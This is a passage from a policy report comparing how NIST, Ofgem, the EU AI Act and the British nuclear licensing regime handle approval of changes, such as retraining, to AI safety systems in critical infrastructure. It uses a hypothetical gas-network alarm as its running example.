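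No public draft of the profile is known. In the spring, NIST's *Concept Note* page offered the note and an invitation to join a mailing list. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft about attacks on AI systems and how to limit them. NIST now labels that work "SI", for "Super Intelligence", so the infrastructure profile could appear under a different name.

Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, has been working in 2026 on AI assurance, or how a company can show others that an AI system is fit for use. Its May 2025 guidance on the ethical use of AI in the energy sector describes good practice and leaves companies' existing legal duties in place. Under such guidance, a grid company would not need Ofgem's approval each time it retrained a model.

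### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a binding law written specifically for AI. It classes certain uses as high-risk, including AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. The examples in its preamble are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

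The preamble describes these safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. An AI alarm on a gas network fits that description. Software that decides how heavily to load a power line is a harder case, because it is part of running the grid. It might still qualify, since the Act's general definition also includes components whose failure would endanger people or property. Chemical plants and oil platforms are not on the list, although AI built into some regulated products, such as pressure equipment, can be high-risk by a separate route.

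Before selling a high-risk system, the supplier, which the Act calls the provider, must manage the system's risks, document how it works, declare how accurate it is and design it so that people can oversee it. The supplier must then assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For infrastructure, the supplier does this assessment itself and doesn't need an outside body's approval.

The supplier must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the supplier did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the supplier determined in advance and described in its technical documents do not count as substantial.

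Whether a retrained version of the alarm with the 0.8 threshold needs a new assessment depends largely on what the supplier originally documented. If the supplier declared that the alarm catches 95 per cent of faults and made no plans for retraining, a retrained version that catches 88 per cent would probably be a substantial modification, and the supplier would have to assess it again. If the supplier had planned for the alarm to keep learning and documented that it would always catch at least 85 per cent, the same change could go ahead without a new assessment.

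Unlike a medical manufacturer, which needs the FDA to agree to its plan, the infrastructure supplier decides for itself that 85 per cent is enough. National authorities can later examine the documents and order corrections, but by then the alarm may have been missing faults for months.

The company that runs the infrastructure has fewer duties under the Act than the supplier. It must follow the supplier's instructions, keep the system's logs and assign competent people to oversee it. If it makes a substantial modification, it takes on the supplier's duties. A grid company that raised the alarm's threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 to reduce false alarms might therefore become legally responsible for assessing the whole system, so it has good reason to ask the supplier first.

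These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Suppliers and regulators may well disagree over whether routine retraining counts as a significant change. If retraining does not count, an alarm installed in 2027 could stay outside these rules for many years.

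### Who would approve the change

None of the documents written for AI combines legal force with a safety case and an outside approver.

| Source | Binding? | Refers to safety cases? | Who approves a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC | No | No | Not specified |
| Adelard | No | Yes | Left to existing arrangements |
| British nuclear site licence | Yes | Yes | The operator, and ONR for the most significant changes |
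| CISA | No | No | The operator |
| Sheh and Stanley | No | No | Not specified |
| EU AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 for infrastructure | No | The supplier, by assessing itself |

The British nuclear licence comes closest to the proposed rule, although it doesn't mention AI. If the retrained alarm protected a British reactor and counted as a modification of the highest grade, the operator would need ONR's agreement before using it. The same retrained alarm could go into service on a European gas network in 2028 without approval from anyone outside the supplier, provided the supplier had planned for the change.
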